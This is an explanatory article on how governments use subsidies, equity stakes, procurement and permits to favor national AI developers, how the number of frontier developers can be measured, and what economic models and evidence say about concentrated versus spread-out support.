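# Industrial policy and public procurement that favor a few national AI developers

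## How governments favor particular AI developers

Industrial policy is government action that aims to change which industries or firms grow, by subsidy, ownership, purchasing, permits or trade measures. Public procurement, the buying of goods and services by government bodies, can serve the same end, since a large enough customer can keep a supplier alive. In artificial intelligence (AI), governments use both to help frontier developers, the organizations that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best level then available, and to help companies that hope to join them. (How near is near enough is a matter of dispute.)

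A national champion is a company that a government singles out for support because it wants a strong domestic firm in the industry. One example is Cohere, a Toronto developer of AI models. Canada's industry minister promised in 2025 to make it "a Canadian champion", and in 2026 the federal government announced it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in the company, according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake*.

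Favoring particular developers matters for AI safety in two ways. It may increase or reduce the number of companies working at the frontier. It might also give a favored developer a long enough lead to spend time making its systems safe, time that a company in a close race would not have. Whether either happens depends first on how government support affects a developer's costs and revenue.

### What frontier training requires

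A developer trains a model by running a vast number of calculations that adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. This requires specialized chips, electricity, data, skilled staff, and enough capital to cover these costs until customers start paying. The computing power these chips supply, called compute, is the largest expense.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reported that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Spending reached nearly $10 billion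 in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI also puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, which exceeded its compute costs, whereas a year earlier revenue had covered only about half of them. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

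Following the leading AI developers costs less than being one, though nobody knows how much less. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for its released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Over roughly a year, the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute, and Z.ai, also Chinese, spent $216 million. A company that watches the leaders can in theory skip many experiments and spend a larger share of its compute budget on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern, with a share of 22.6 percent compared with OpenAI's 9.6 percent. Z.ai's share of 12.3 percent hardly fits, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from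 three companies.

When a government makes one input cheaper, a developer's savings depend on that input's share of total cost. Akimitsu's study of AI supply chains, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the standard rule that the elasticity of unit cost with respect to an input's price equals the input's cost share. If chips make up half of the cost, a 10 percent cut in their price saves about 5 percent overall. For a group of earlier models, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put computing hardware at 47 to 64 percent of development cost, research staff at 29 to 49 percent and energy at 2 to 6 percent. With those shares, a 10 percent cut in the price of electricity would save well under 1 percent of the total. The shares have surely changed since, but energy's share would have to be much larger before a discount on electricity decided who trains frontier models.

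### The levers

The simplest way for a government to favor a developer is a grant, which covers part of the developer's costs and does not have to be repaid. A loan must be repaid, so its value to the developer depends on how much better the government's terms are than those a bank or investor would have demanded. For a young company that no bank would lend to, that value may be as large as the loan itself.

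When a government takes an equity stake in a developer, the developer gets cash that it never repays, and the existing owners give up part of the company. Canada will pay Cohere in stages and wants regular reports on jobs and investment in the country. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, told BetaKit that the deal gives Canadians "a seat at the table", and that a planned C$500 million fund for smaller technology companies should also "crowd in capital" (attract private investors). The same public money does far more for a challenger than for a leader. Even if the C$1.6 billion is counted as US dollars, it would cover only about two weeks of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at the third-quarter rate, but it is several times what Z.ai spent on research compute in a year.

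A government can take a stake in an AI company without supporting it. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated the idea of leading AI companies giving US sovereign funds 5 percent of their equity. President Trump has also explored public stakes. His stated purpose, Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'*, is to let the American public share in the gains. A company that gives away shares receives no cash and does not lower its costs. At most, it gains a shareholder with an interest in its success.

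A government can also buy or rent chips and allocate computing time on them to outside users, sparing those users their largest expense. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) describes the IndiaAI Mission, a program of about $1.14 billion that combines public investment in computing infrastructure with the development of multilingual AI tools by private firms such as Sarvam AI.

Governments also support developers by buying their products, which raises their revenue. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) reports that China's national AI initiatives of 2015 to 2018 included government purchases of innovative products, alongside financing and easier access to data. A contract is usually worth less to the supplier than its face value because of the cost of delivery, but for AI models that cost can be small. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of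 revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. A government that buys access to a model at ordinary prices is therefore largely funding the development of the next model.

Land and permits cost the treasury little and may be worth more to a developer than cash. In the United States, a typical new power generator now waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008, and Akimitsu argues that access to power increasingly determines who can build new data centers. Energy is a small share of cost, so the benefit of a fast permit is time. A developer that gets its data center running two years before a competitor has two years of extra compute, and the competitor cannot recover that time by spending more.

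Through diplomatic sponsorship, a government helps developers deal with foreign customers and governments. The American AI Exports Program invites groups of companies to offer packages of chips, models, security measures and applications to buyers abroad. Designation can bring official promotion, access to federal financing and priority review of export licenses, but it does not guarantee a loan, a license or an order, according to unwire.hk's *特朗普政府擬選逾 20 間 AI「國家冠軍」 NVIDIA、OpenAI 入圍助拓海外市場* (2026). This help mostly raises expected revenue. Sponsorship can also be political and domestic, as when President Trump presented Stargate, a data-center joint venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and other investors, at the White House.

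### Open and selective support

Support is open when any firm that meets published conditions may qualify, and selective when the government names the firms. The investment in Cohere is selective, and it drew the usual complaint about such support. BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* reports that some industry experts asked whether the government should be picking winners at all and objected that the terms were opaque.

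Many programs combine open applications with official discretion. The American export program took applications from the whole industry and received 78 proposals, but the Commerce Secretary makes the final choice. In mid-November 2026, before any official list, Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that there would be more than two dozen "national champions", including OpenAI and Anthropic. Because those two compete directly, a list that includes both would favor American firms over Chinese ones but do little to favor one American frontier developer over another.

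A rule open to every company can still favor a few in practice. For example, if a government offered a tax break for data centers of a gigawatt or more, only companies able to raise about $38 billion for one would claim it.

European experts seem to prefer broad support for smaller AI firms to a focus on large companies. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a policy Delphi, a survey that explores where a panel of experts disagrees. On a five-point scale of agreement, the panel gave 3.95 to the idea that the European Union should support an ecosystem of AI startups and smaller firms. A focus on the EU's own large AI companies got 2.79, slightly below neutral. These ratings are opinions about what Europe should do and don't show which kind of support produces more frontier developers.

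### Soft levers and legal barriers

All the measures above strengthen some firms but leave others free to compete. A state might also exclude competitors by law, for instance by requiring a license for large training runs and granting it to only one developer.

Favoring some developers can amount to shutting out others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would eventually conduct most or all of the largest training runs. Frontier projects would go "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". The proposal would not ban private developers from frontier training, but it allows for chip makers to sell the most advanced chips preferentially, or at some point exclusively, to the partnership. Under preferential sale, a private developer could still wait its turn or use somewhat worse chips,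 while exclusive sale would effectively be a barrier to entry. Akimitsu makes the general point that a producer who cannot obtain a scarce input cannot make the product at any price. One company supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the chips in question, so a government with authority over that company's sales could shut out most newcomers without passing a law about AI.

It is harder to explain why domestic rivals disappear when a government uses soft levers instead of a barrier, because the rivals may legally stay in the market and investors are still willing to fund it.

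### The reasons governments give

Governments mostly defend their support on grounds other than safety. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's finance minister, told an audience in Ottawa that "scale matters" in strategic industries and noted that other countries had backed their own AI champions. The American export program exists to win foreign business that might otherwise go to Chinese suppliers. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) lists a wider range of motives from national AI policies, namely growth, economic security, control over data, independence from foreign technology, and the protection of language and culture. One of its examples is South Korea, where OpenAI's GPT-4 described ownership of the Dokdo islets as disputed with Japan. The answer contradicted the government's position and spurred Korean efforts to build national models.

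Governments attach conditions to the money that reflect their motives for providing it. Canada, for example, wants Cohere to report on jobs and investment. If selective support makes AI safer, it will probably do so as a side effect.

### The champion argument

The case that it would have this side effect needs five premises:

1. Selective support strengthens a few firms.
2. Other firms then leave the frontier or never enter it.
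3. Foreign states do not respond with firms of their own.
4. Fewer rivals, or a longer lead, allow more safety work.
5. The favored firm does that work.

A lead here is how far the best developer is ahead of the next, measured in months or in points on a benchmark (a standard test of AI models). Developers are racing when they move faster, or spend less on safety, because a rival might get there first. The idea behind premise 4 is that a lead reduces racing.

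The argument depends on a chain of premises, so it can be weaker than it looks even if each one is plausible. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about a 33 percent chance. Premise 2 would be unnecessary if support lengthened the leader's lead while every rival stayed in business. Premise 3 would still be necessary, because a government-funded foreign competitor adds a rival and may also shorten the lead.

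The Canadian case only partly fits the argument. The government strengthened a chosen firm, as premise 1 requires, but that firm was a challenger, so if the money works, the frontier gains a company. The argument fits best where a state backs a developer that is already ahead. To make much difference to such a developer, the state has to provide a very large sum or something that money cannot quickly buy.

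### The opposite argument

The opposite view is that state support increases the number of developers. A government funds a company that would have stayed too small to compete on private investment alone. As that company grows, a second government fears depending on it and funds its own. Because both governments want independence rather than profit, they have a reason to keep funding companies that lose money, so firms that would otherwise have closed stay open. The result is more developers, perhaps closer together in capability, and whoever leads has less time for safety work before others catch up.

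The second step in that story is reactive entry, in which a new developer exists because one government responded to another's actions. Singh and Sengupta, of the consulting company Accenture, write that large American companies dominate AI infrastructure and models, that governments worry about relying on foreign providers, and that homegrown alternatives have followed, including the French developer Mistral, Saudi Arabia's state-backed HUMAIN and the firms in India's program. Their account is good evidence of governments' motives but weaker evidence of reactive entry in the strict sense. The American companies grew mainly on money from private investors and customers, so other governments may be responding to those companies' success rather than to anything the US government did.

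A new national developer does not always affect competition at the frontier. HUMAIN's task, for example, is to build Arabic-language models for regional and global markets. Such a company does not count against premise 3 if its models never come near the best ones, but it seriously weakens the premise if they are less than a year behind and put competitive pressure on the leading developer.

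## What counts as a frontier developer, and how many there are

Premises 2 and 3 of the champion argument are claims about the number of frontier developers, which depends on how close to the best a developer must be to count. People measure this by training compute, by distance from the best model on a benchmark, or by months behind the best model. For October 2026, these measures can give counts from three to thirteen.

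### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

Training compute is a practical measure for regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but can't know a model's abilities until the model exists. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the European Union's AI Act places requirements on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The US AI Diffusion Framework, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10²⁶.

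A fixed compute threshold falls further behind the frontier every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and few of those will be close to the best. These figures also count models, not developers, and one developer can release many models.

Compute is also hard to observe from outside. To find large models from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest of three models known to exceed 10²⁵ operations: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. The count based on compute therefore depends partly on benchmarks. A compute threshold also leaves out any developer that gets frontier results from unusually little compute, which is the kind of newcomer a government with a small budget might hope to fund.

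### Distance on a benchmark

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine sets of tests into an Intelligence Index that weights knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge equally. On October 30, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the company's *LLM Leaderboard* with 59 points. Counting only each developer's best model, Anthropic followed with 58, OpenAI with 57, Meta with 50, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI with 46, and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, with 35.

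Three developers were within 5 points of the leader, and five were within 15. Any cut-off from 13 to 23 points gives the same five, because no developer scored between Moonshot and SpaceXAI. A cut-off of 30 points gives thirteen. The count within 15 points is a little fragile, since Meta's score of 50 belongs to a model called Muse Wonder Full, for which the leaderboard lists no price or speed. Without that model, Meta's best score would be 43, which is 16 points behind the leader, and four developers would be within 15.

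Those figures come from version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis had launched three days earlier. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which copies the scores daily, shows Anthropic leading on October 16 with 57.6 points under the previous version.

| Distance from the leader | October 16, previous version | October 30, version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points | 4 (all American) | 3 (all American) |
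| Within 15 points | 10 (5 American, 5 Chinese) | 5 (4 American, 1 Chinese) |
| Within 20 points | 13 (5 American, 7 Chinese, 1 French) | 5 (4 American, 1 Chinese) |

Half of the developers within 15 points of the leader fell out of that range in two weeks, although none of them had closed or got worse. Google and Moonshot released better models during that time, but the new tests explain most of the change. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 went from 11 points behind the leader to 24, and it would have been 23 points behind without Google's new model.

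Claude Fable 5 led Grok 4.5 by 6 points on the Artificial Analysis index in July (60 to 54) and by almost 11 in mid-October (49.6 to 38.8), because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 of the index replaced its predecessor. A gap in points therefore means little without the index version and date. For this reason, Raschka (2026) records both with each score in a gallery of model designs.

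The index is also limited mainly to English text, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company measures speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately, so a developer like HUMAIN may be more useful to Arabic speakers than its score suggests.

### Months behind the best model

A developer's lag is the time since any model first matched the score of that developer's current best model. If that score is s, and the first model to score at least s came out on date T(s), the lag on date t is t − T(s).

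Each developer's lag can be calculated from the scores and release dates that LLMBase listed on October 16. Mistral's best model scored 38.4 points. The first model on the list to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on March 5, so Mistral was a little over seven months behind. Xiaomi's best model scored 46.3 points, a level first passed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on June 9, so Xiaomi was about four months behind. Four developers (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google) lagged by less than three months, and eleven lagged by less than five.

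An advantage of lag over distance in points is that it depends only on the order of the scores, so a new version of the index that stretched the scale without reordering the models would leave every lag unchanged. But lag is a coarse measure. Claude Fable 5 scored nearly 8 points higher than any earlier model on the list, and six developers' best scores fell within that gap. All six therefore had the same lag, even though the strongest was almost 3 points ahead of the weakest.

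Months are the natural unit for assessing the claim that a leader can use its lead for safety work, because that work would use up time. A four-month lag means that the follower is where the leader was four months ago, not that it will draw level in four months. The leader may have sped up or slowed down since then.

A more serious weakness of both benchmark measures is that they cover only released models. In early September, Google's best released model ranked tenth on the index, and its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, due in June, had not appeared. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that many industry insiders doubted whether Google could still catch up. Eight weeks later, Google ranked first. It is very unlikely to have left the frontier and returned in that time, so a count based on released models would have wrongly excluded it. The leader's actual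 lead may also be longer than its public one if it is holding back a stronger model.

### The count since 2023

By the end of 2023, at least three developers, OpenAI, Inflection and Google, had announced models above 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI used their three models as its yardstick. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ was Grok-3, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in February 2025. About 30 notable models were projected to exceed 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030, if the trend held. There seems to be no published count of the developers above either threshold in late 2026. A running total would overstate the number still competing, because it would include any developer that trained one large model and then gave up.

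One or two developers at a time led the benchmark index for most of the period since late 2022, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Then the group behind them grew quickly. In early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 points. By July 17, Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Z.ai and Meta did too.

The group within 5 points of the leader changed much less. The table below puts together scores from The Decoder, Artificial Analysis and LLMBase.

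| Date in 2026 | Leader's score | Developers within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year (version 4.0) | 50 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| July 17 | 60 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot |
| September (version 4.3) | 53 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta |
| October 16 | 57.6 | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Google |
| October 30 (version 5) | 59 | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| November 29 (version 5) | 64.8 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |

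A five-point gap did not mean the same thing on each of these dates, and Meta in September and Google in mid-October are borderline because each was 5 points behind after rounding. Still, the count was three or four every time. It always included Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google, Moonshot and Meta qualified only on some dates. A government checking whether its champion had reached the frontier could therefore get a different answer from one month to the next.

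The lead was often short. OpenAI held first place at the start of the year, and Anthropic had it by June. The two were tied at 53 points when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3. Google took the lead with Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 and held it for twelve days, until Anthropic released the higher-scoring Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Twelve days is too short for much safety work, though a developer may be further ahead internally than the public ranking shows.

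Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed models, and the size of the gap again depends on the measure. On October 16 the best open-weight model was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, released about three and a half months after the first closed model to reach its level. It was 11 points behind the leader. Two weeks later, under version 5, the best open-weight models scored 32 and trailed the leader by 27 points.

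Open weights also make frontier developers harder to count, because a company can start from another developer's model. Multiverse Computing built its Quasar 1.2 on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and LLMBase lists Quasar at 23 points, only 3 below Mistral's latest model. It is debatable whether such a company "trains" a model in the sense required to count as a frontier developer. Multiverse probably could not have reached that score without Z.ai's work, so it adds less competition than an independent developer with the same score would.

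### National and world counts

A policy can lower the number of frontier developers in one country while raising the number in the world. On October 30, four American developers and one Chinese developer were within 15 points. Suppose Washington backed one of the four so heavily that another gave up, and France and Canada, worried about depending on the favored company, then spent enough to bring Mistral and Cohere within 15 points. The American count would fall from four to three, which would look like consolidation from Washington, but the world count would rise from five to six, and the favored company would have more rivals than before.

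In October 2026, Mistral was 33 points behind the leader and Cohere 53, so France and Canada each had a national champion but no frontier developer at any of the three cut-offs. China's count depends far more on the cut-off than the American count does. One Chinese developer and four American ones were within 15 points of the leader, while eight Chinese developers and five American ones were within 30. If developers up to 30 points behind still put pressure on the leader, most of its rivals were Chinese.

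For racing, the world count matters more, since a leader can lose its place to a foreign company as easily as to a domestic one. The national count matters for a different reason. A government can set rules for every developer on its own territory, so having fewer of them may make supervision easier even if the race abroad goes on. (Whether state support changed either count is a separate question from how to measure it.)

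### The number of firms and their concentration

Five developers of equal size and one giant with four small followers both count as five firms. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure concentration, tells them apart. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is a developer's share of the total, as a fraction. H equals 1 when one developer has everything and 1/n when n developers have equal shares. Competition authorities often use percentages instead, which makes the maximum 10,000.

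The effective number of firms is 1/H, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. The shares below are invented.

| Case | Shares of compute (percent) | Firms | H | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 5 | 0.285 | 3.5 |
| The state supports the leader | 60, 20, 10, 6, 4 | 5 | 0.415 | 2.4 |
| Three small champions enter instead | 38.8, 29.1, 14.6, 9.7, 4.9, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 0.268 | 3.7 |

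When the state supports the leader, no firm leaves the market, but the effective number of firms falls by about a third. When three governments each create a small champion, the number of firms rises by 60 percent, but the effective number barely changes. Premise 2 could therefore be false by a plain count of firms even if a similar claim were true, that the remaining rivals had become too small to threaten the leader.

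Real shares would have to come from estimates. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the leading developers rent or use, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. These totals overstate the research effort of a developer with many users, because they include the computing power that serves customers. At Anthropic, that is perhaps a third of the spending.

The effective number of developers can also mislead readers about how far ahead the leader is. If two developers each have half of the compute, the effective number is 2 and they may be nearly tied. If one developer has half and five others have a tenth each, the effective number is 3.3. That looks more competitive, but the leader has five times the compute of its nearest rival. If compute decides who is ahead, that leader has a longer lead than either of the two equal developers.

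## How subsidies change the number of firms

A developer enters the frontier, or stays there, if it expects its sales to cover its costs. Many of those costs are fixed, meaning they stay the same however many customers the developer serves. A subsidy can change the number of frontier developers by changing who pays the fixed costs or how large those costs are.

### Why fixed costs limit the number of firms

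Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the costs of a general-purpose model into three kinds. Pre-training, which creates the model, is a large fixed cost. The compute alone for Google's Gemini Ultra, trained in 2023, cost an estimated $130 million. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, adds a much smaller fixed cost for each use. Answering customers' requests is a low variable cost. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens of output from its GPT-4o model, which was probably close to the cost of producing them.

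Training a model is a fixed cost, so a developer's average cost falls as it sells more. If ten developers each train a model for the same customers, revenue from those customers has to cover ten training runs. As more developers enter, revenue eventually won't cover all their training costs.

Spending on compute for frontier models has roughly tripled every year. Korinek and Vipra argue that a market of a given size can therefore support fewer and fewer developers and is pushed toward natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. But the market is growing too, and they don't claim to know whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

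In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) described OpenAI as the clear market leader and expected concentration at the frontier. Events since the paper's first draft give this theory mixed support. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models better than the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. The sixteen developers are weak evidence against the theory, because GPT-4 was already 20 months old. Vipra and Korinek had written that costs at the 2023 level would not deter newcomers for long, and that the serious barrier was the cost of building larger models. xAI's rise is stronger evidence against the theory, because it suggests that anyone willing to spend enough can reach the frontier.

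Market shares show little concentration so far. Akimitsu puts the Herfindahl index for the use of frontier models at about 1,150 on the 10,000-point scale, which is what nearly nine firms of equal size would produce. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. But usage doesn't reliably show which developers can pay for the next frontier model, because a developer can win many customers with a cheap model that is well behind the best.

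### Costs that return with each generation

A company that has built a steel mill will run it as long as sales cover ore, energy and wages, because closing it would not recover the construction cost, which economists call a sunk cost. A developer that has trained a model is in the same position, but only until customers move to something better. In November 2024, each of the four top-ranked developers had released or updated its best model within the previous three months, and OpenAI had updated GPT-4 seven times in less than 20 months.

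A frontier developer therefore has to decide repeatedly whether to pay the fixed cost. Because the cost recurs, it can drive out existing firms as well as keep out newcomers. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra suspect that rising investment requirements played an important part in all three deals.

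Some of a developer's fixed costs pay for things that last longer than one model. A data center serves several generations of models, and so does the staff's experience. Developers are therefore somewhere between the steel mill and a company that starts from nothing with each model.

### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that n identical firms sell AI models. Each earns 900/(n + 1)² per generation before fixed costs and must pay a fixed cost of 50. This formula is standard for a market in which identical firms choose how much to sell and the price adjusts. Earnings per firm fall quickly as n rises because each firm gets a smaller share of the market and the price drops.

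| Firms | Earnings of each | Left after a fixed cost of 50 | Left after a fixed cost of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 175 | 145 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 56.25 | 6.25 | −23.75 |
| 4 | 36 | −14 | −44 |

At a fixed cost of 50, three firms survive. A fourth would earn only 36, so it stays out.

Now a government offers a fourth firm 15 per generation. The firm earns 36, receives 15, pays 50 and has 1 left, so it enters. The three original firms now earn 36 each as well. If they have already paid their fixed costs and never have to pay them again, they all stay, because earning 36 is better than earning nothing. If they must pay 50 for the next generation, each of them loses 14. One of them leaves, each remaining firm's earnings return to 56.25, and the market again has three firms, including the subsidized one.

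At that point the champion makes 6.25 without the subsidy, and the firm it displaced cannot come back, because as a fourth firm it would earn only 36. A temporary subsidy can therefore permanently replace one firm with another. This holds only if the champion is as good as the firm it replaced. If its costs were 10 higher per generation, it would lose 3.75 even in a market of three, and the government would have to keep paying. Keeping all four equal firms in business would cost more, since each would need 14 per generation, or 56 in total.

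Support for a leader can instead reduce the number of firms. Suppose the leader uses government money to train a much larger model, and customers will no longer pay for anything smaller. The cost of keeping up rises from 50 to 80. If all three firms stayed, they would lose 23.75 each, so one leaves and the remaining two make a profit of 20 each.

The leader would gain from this even without a subsidy if it could be sure that a rival would quit, because 20 is more than 6.25. But it can't be sure, and might run out of money first. A subsidy of 23.75 per generation lets it break even while all three firms remain, so it can wait for a rival to quit. The remaining rival also ends up with more money than it had before, so the state-backed leader may not face less pressure even though it has one fewer rival.

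The general rule follows from the formula. Call the 900 the market size, S, and the fixed cost F. A firm survives without help if S/(n + 1)² is at least F, so the number of firms is the largest whole number n for which

n + 1 ≤ √(S/F)

With S = 900 and F = 50, the right side is about 4.24, which gives three firms. Support for a laggard doesn't change S or F but pays one firm to enter anyway, so it adds a firm or replaces one. Support for a leader can remove a firm if it raises F. If the leader keeps the money, F stays at 50 and all three firms survive.

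Under the same rule, the number of firms also depends on how fast the market grows relative to fixed costs, which remains an open question. If both triple, the number of firms stays at three, but if fixed costs triple while the market only doubles, it falls to two. If the market grew by about 39 percent and costs did not change, a fourth firm could enter without a subsidy.

Firms will probably exit more slowly than in the example. Investors may fund losses for years, and a developer with cash reserves as large as Anthropic's could cover them itself. Meta could give its Llama models away because its main income came from advertising. The example also assumes fairly mild price competition. If firms with identical products undercut one another until price equals variable cost, none can recover a fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to that point in 2024, but Anthropic's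 prices in 2026 were well above the cost of serving customers.

### Concentrated and spread-out subsidies

In *Industrial Policy and Competition*, Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015) studied whether governments do better to concentrate support on a few firms or spread it, using data on medium and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. Their main analysis covers about a million yearly observations of domestic firms in which the state held at most a minority stake. The share of all manufacturers receiving subsidies rose from 9.4 percent in 1998 to 15.1 percent in 2004, and between 40 and 50 percent paid less tax than the standard rate.

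The authors calculated a Herfindahl index for each industry in each city, using each firm's share of the support. They subtracted it from 1, so a score of 0 means one firm got all the support and a score near 1 means it was spread over many. They then compared each firm with itself in other years to see whether it was more productive when support in its industry was more widely spread. Productivity here means the output a firm gets from given amounts of labor, capital and materials. They left each firm's own support out of its score because successful firms may attract more support.

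Moving from fully concentrated to fully spread-out subsidies was associated with 3.9 percentage points higher productivity. The estimates were 8.6 to 10.3 points for tax holidays and 5.7 to 8.5 for cheap loans. Actual differences between places were smaller than the full range, and a typical difference in subsidies (one standard deviation) corresponds to about 1.3 points. Giving more weight to support for young firms raised the subsidy estimate from 3.2 to 10.2 points under the study's preferred productivity measure, while giving more weight to support for large firms lowered it to 2.6.

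Aghion and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of two large firms that would rather make different products than compete. If both can get support for the same line of business, they are more likely to both enter it, and each has to innovate to get ahead of the other. A tax holiday for only one of them would not have this effect.

Other results in the study are weaker. The study concludes that subsidies work better in industries that were already competitive, but its estimate of this effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Firms with low-interest loans were less productive than others, and higher tariffs in competitive industries were associated with lower productivity. When subsidies were spread evenly, market share shifted slightly less toward the most productive firms, perhaps because the subsidies kept weak firms going. Support weighted toward young firms did not have this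 drawback.

The study's design does not fully establish cause and effect. A booming local industry attracts more firms, which means more subsidy recipients, and its firms may be improving for unrelated reasons. Subsidies may also have little effect on average, even if their distribution matters. In the same data, receiving a subsidy raised a firm's productivity by only about 1 percent. A report on separate research, *Chinese government's corporate subsidies have had little effect on firms' productivity*, describes a similarly small effect.

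In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) review the wider literature and argue that older studies mostly reported correlations that were hard to interpret, while recent work with better methods is on the whole more favorable to industrial policy. That weakens the old presumption that government intervention always does harm, but it doesn't settle how many firms a government should back.

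### Picking winners

A column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, distinguishes two objections to picking winners. A well-meaning government may lack the information to choose correctly, and even a well-informed one may fall under the influence of the firms it supports, which will steer its money toward themselves.

The information problem is severe in AI because the ranking of developers changes so fast. Inflection had one of the largest models at the end of 2023, and a government could reasonably have chosen it as a national champion. Three months later its founders had gone to Microsoft. In the autumn of 2023, xAI was about six months old and had not yet shown what it could do, but by the following August it was among the top three.

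Capture is a larger danger when the support goes to one firm, because that firm has the most to gain from lobbying. Aghion and colleagues suggest that firms will lobby less for aid that goes to many competitors, since they expect less profit from it. In the worked example, a favored leader can gain even without more money. If it persuades the government to adopt a rule that costs every developer 30 per generation, the fixed cost rises to 80 and a competitor has to leave. (The rule might still be worth having for other reasons.)

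The reply to both objections is that a government that refuses to choose also favors some firms, the ones already ahead. Established developers have secured chips, data and experienced staff, and a newcomer often has to pay a premium to hire their staff. Private investors also pick winners, and a government that stays out accepts the results. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI asked its investors not to back its rivals.

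This reply shows that staying out is not neutral, but a government could still choose worse than the market. The reply is most persuasive when a capable challenger lacks money for reasons unrelated to its quality. If investors have looked at a company and declined to fund it, the government needs a reason to think they were wrong, or a goal they don't share, such as independence from foreign suppliers.

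A government that doesn't trust itself to choose an AI developer could subsidize the companies that use AI models and let them choose. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes such a subsidy in a theoretical model. An established developer sets its price and decides how much to disclose to help customers adapt its AI model. A customer builds an application on that AI model, and in the next period a new developer offers an alternative. Experience with the first AI model makes the customer reluctant to switch, so the established developer may charge little at first to keep the customer later.

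A subsidy can end that strategy. Because the government now pays for part of each use, a high price drives away fewer customers. Under some conditions, the established developer raises its price by more than the subsidy and discloses less, so the customer pays more than before and finds the model harder to adapt. Under other conditions, a small subsidy benefits both developers and the customer, who moves to the newcomer in the second period. A subsidy that leaves the choice to customers can strengthen the established developer or help its rival, depending largely on how much customers learn from using one model.

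### What carries over to AI

The reasoning about fixed costs fits AI better than it fits most manufacturing, because training costs are large and recur with each generation of models. The information and capture problems also apply to AI, and faster change makes the information problem worse. Nobody has measured how many frontier developers the market can support, so the numbers in the example show only the direction of each effect.

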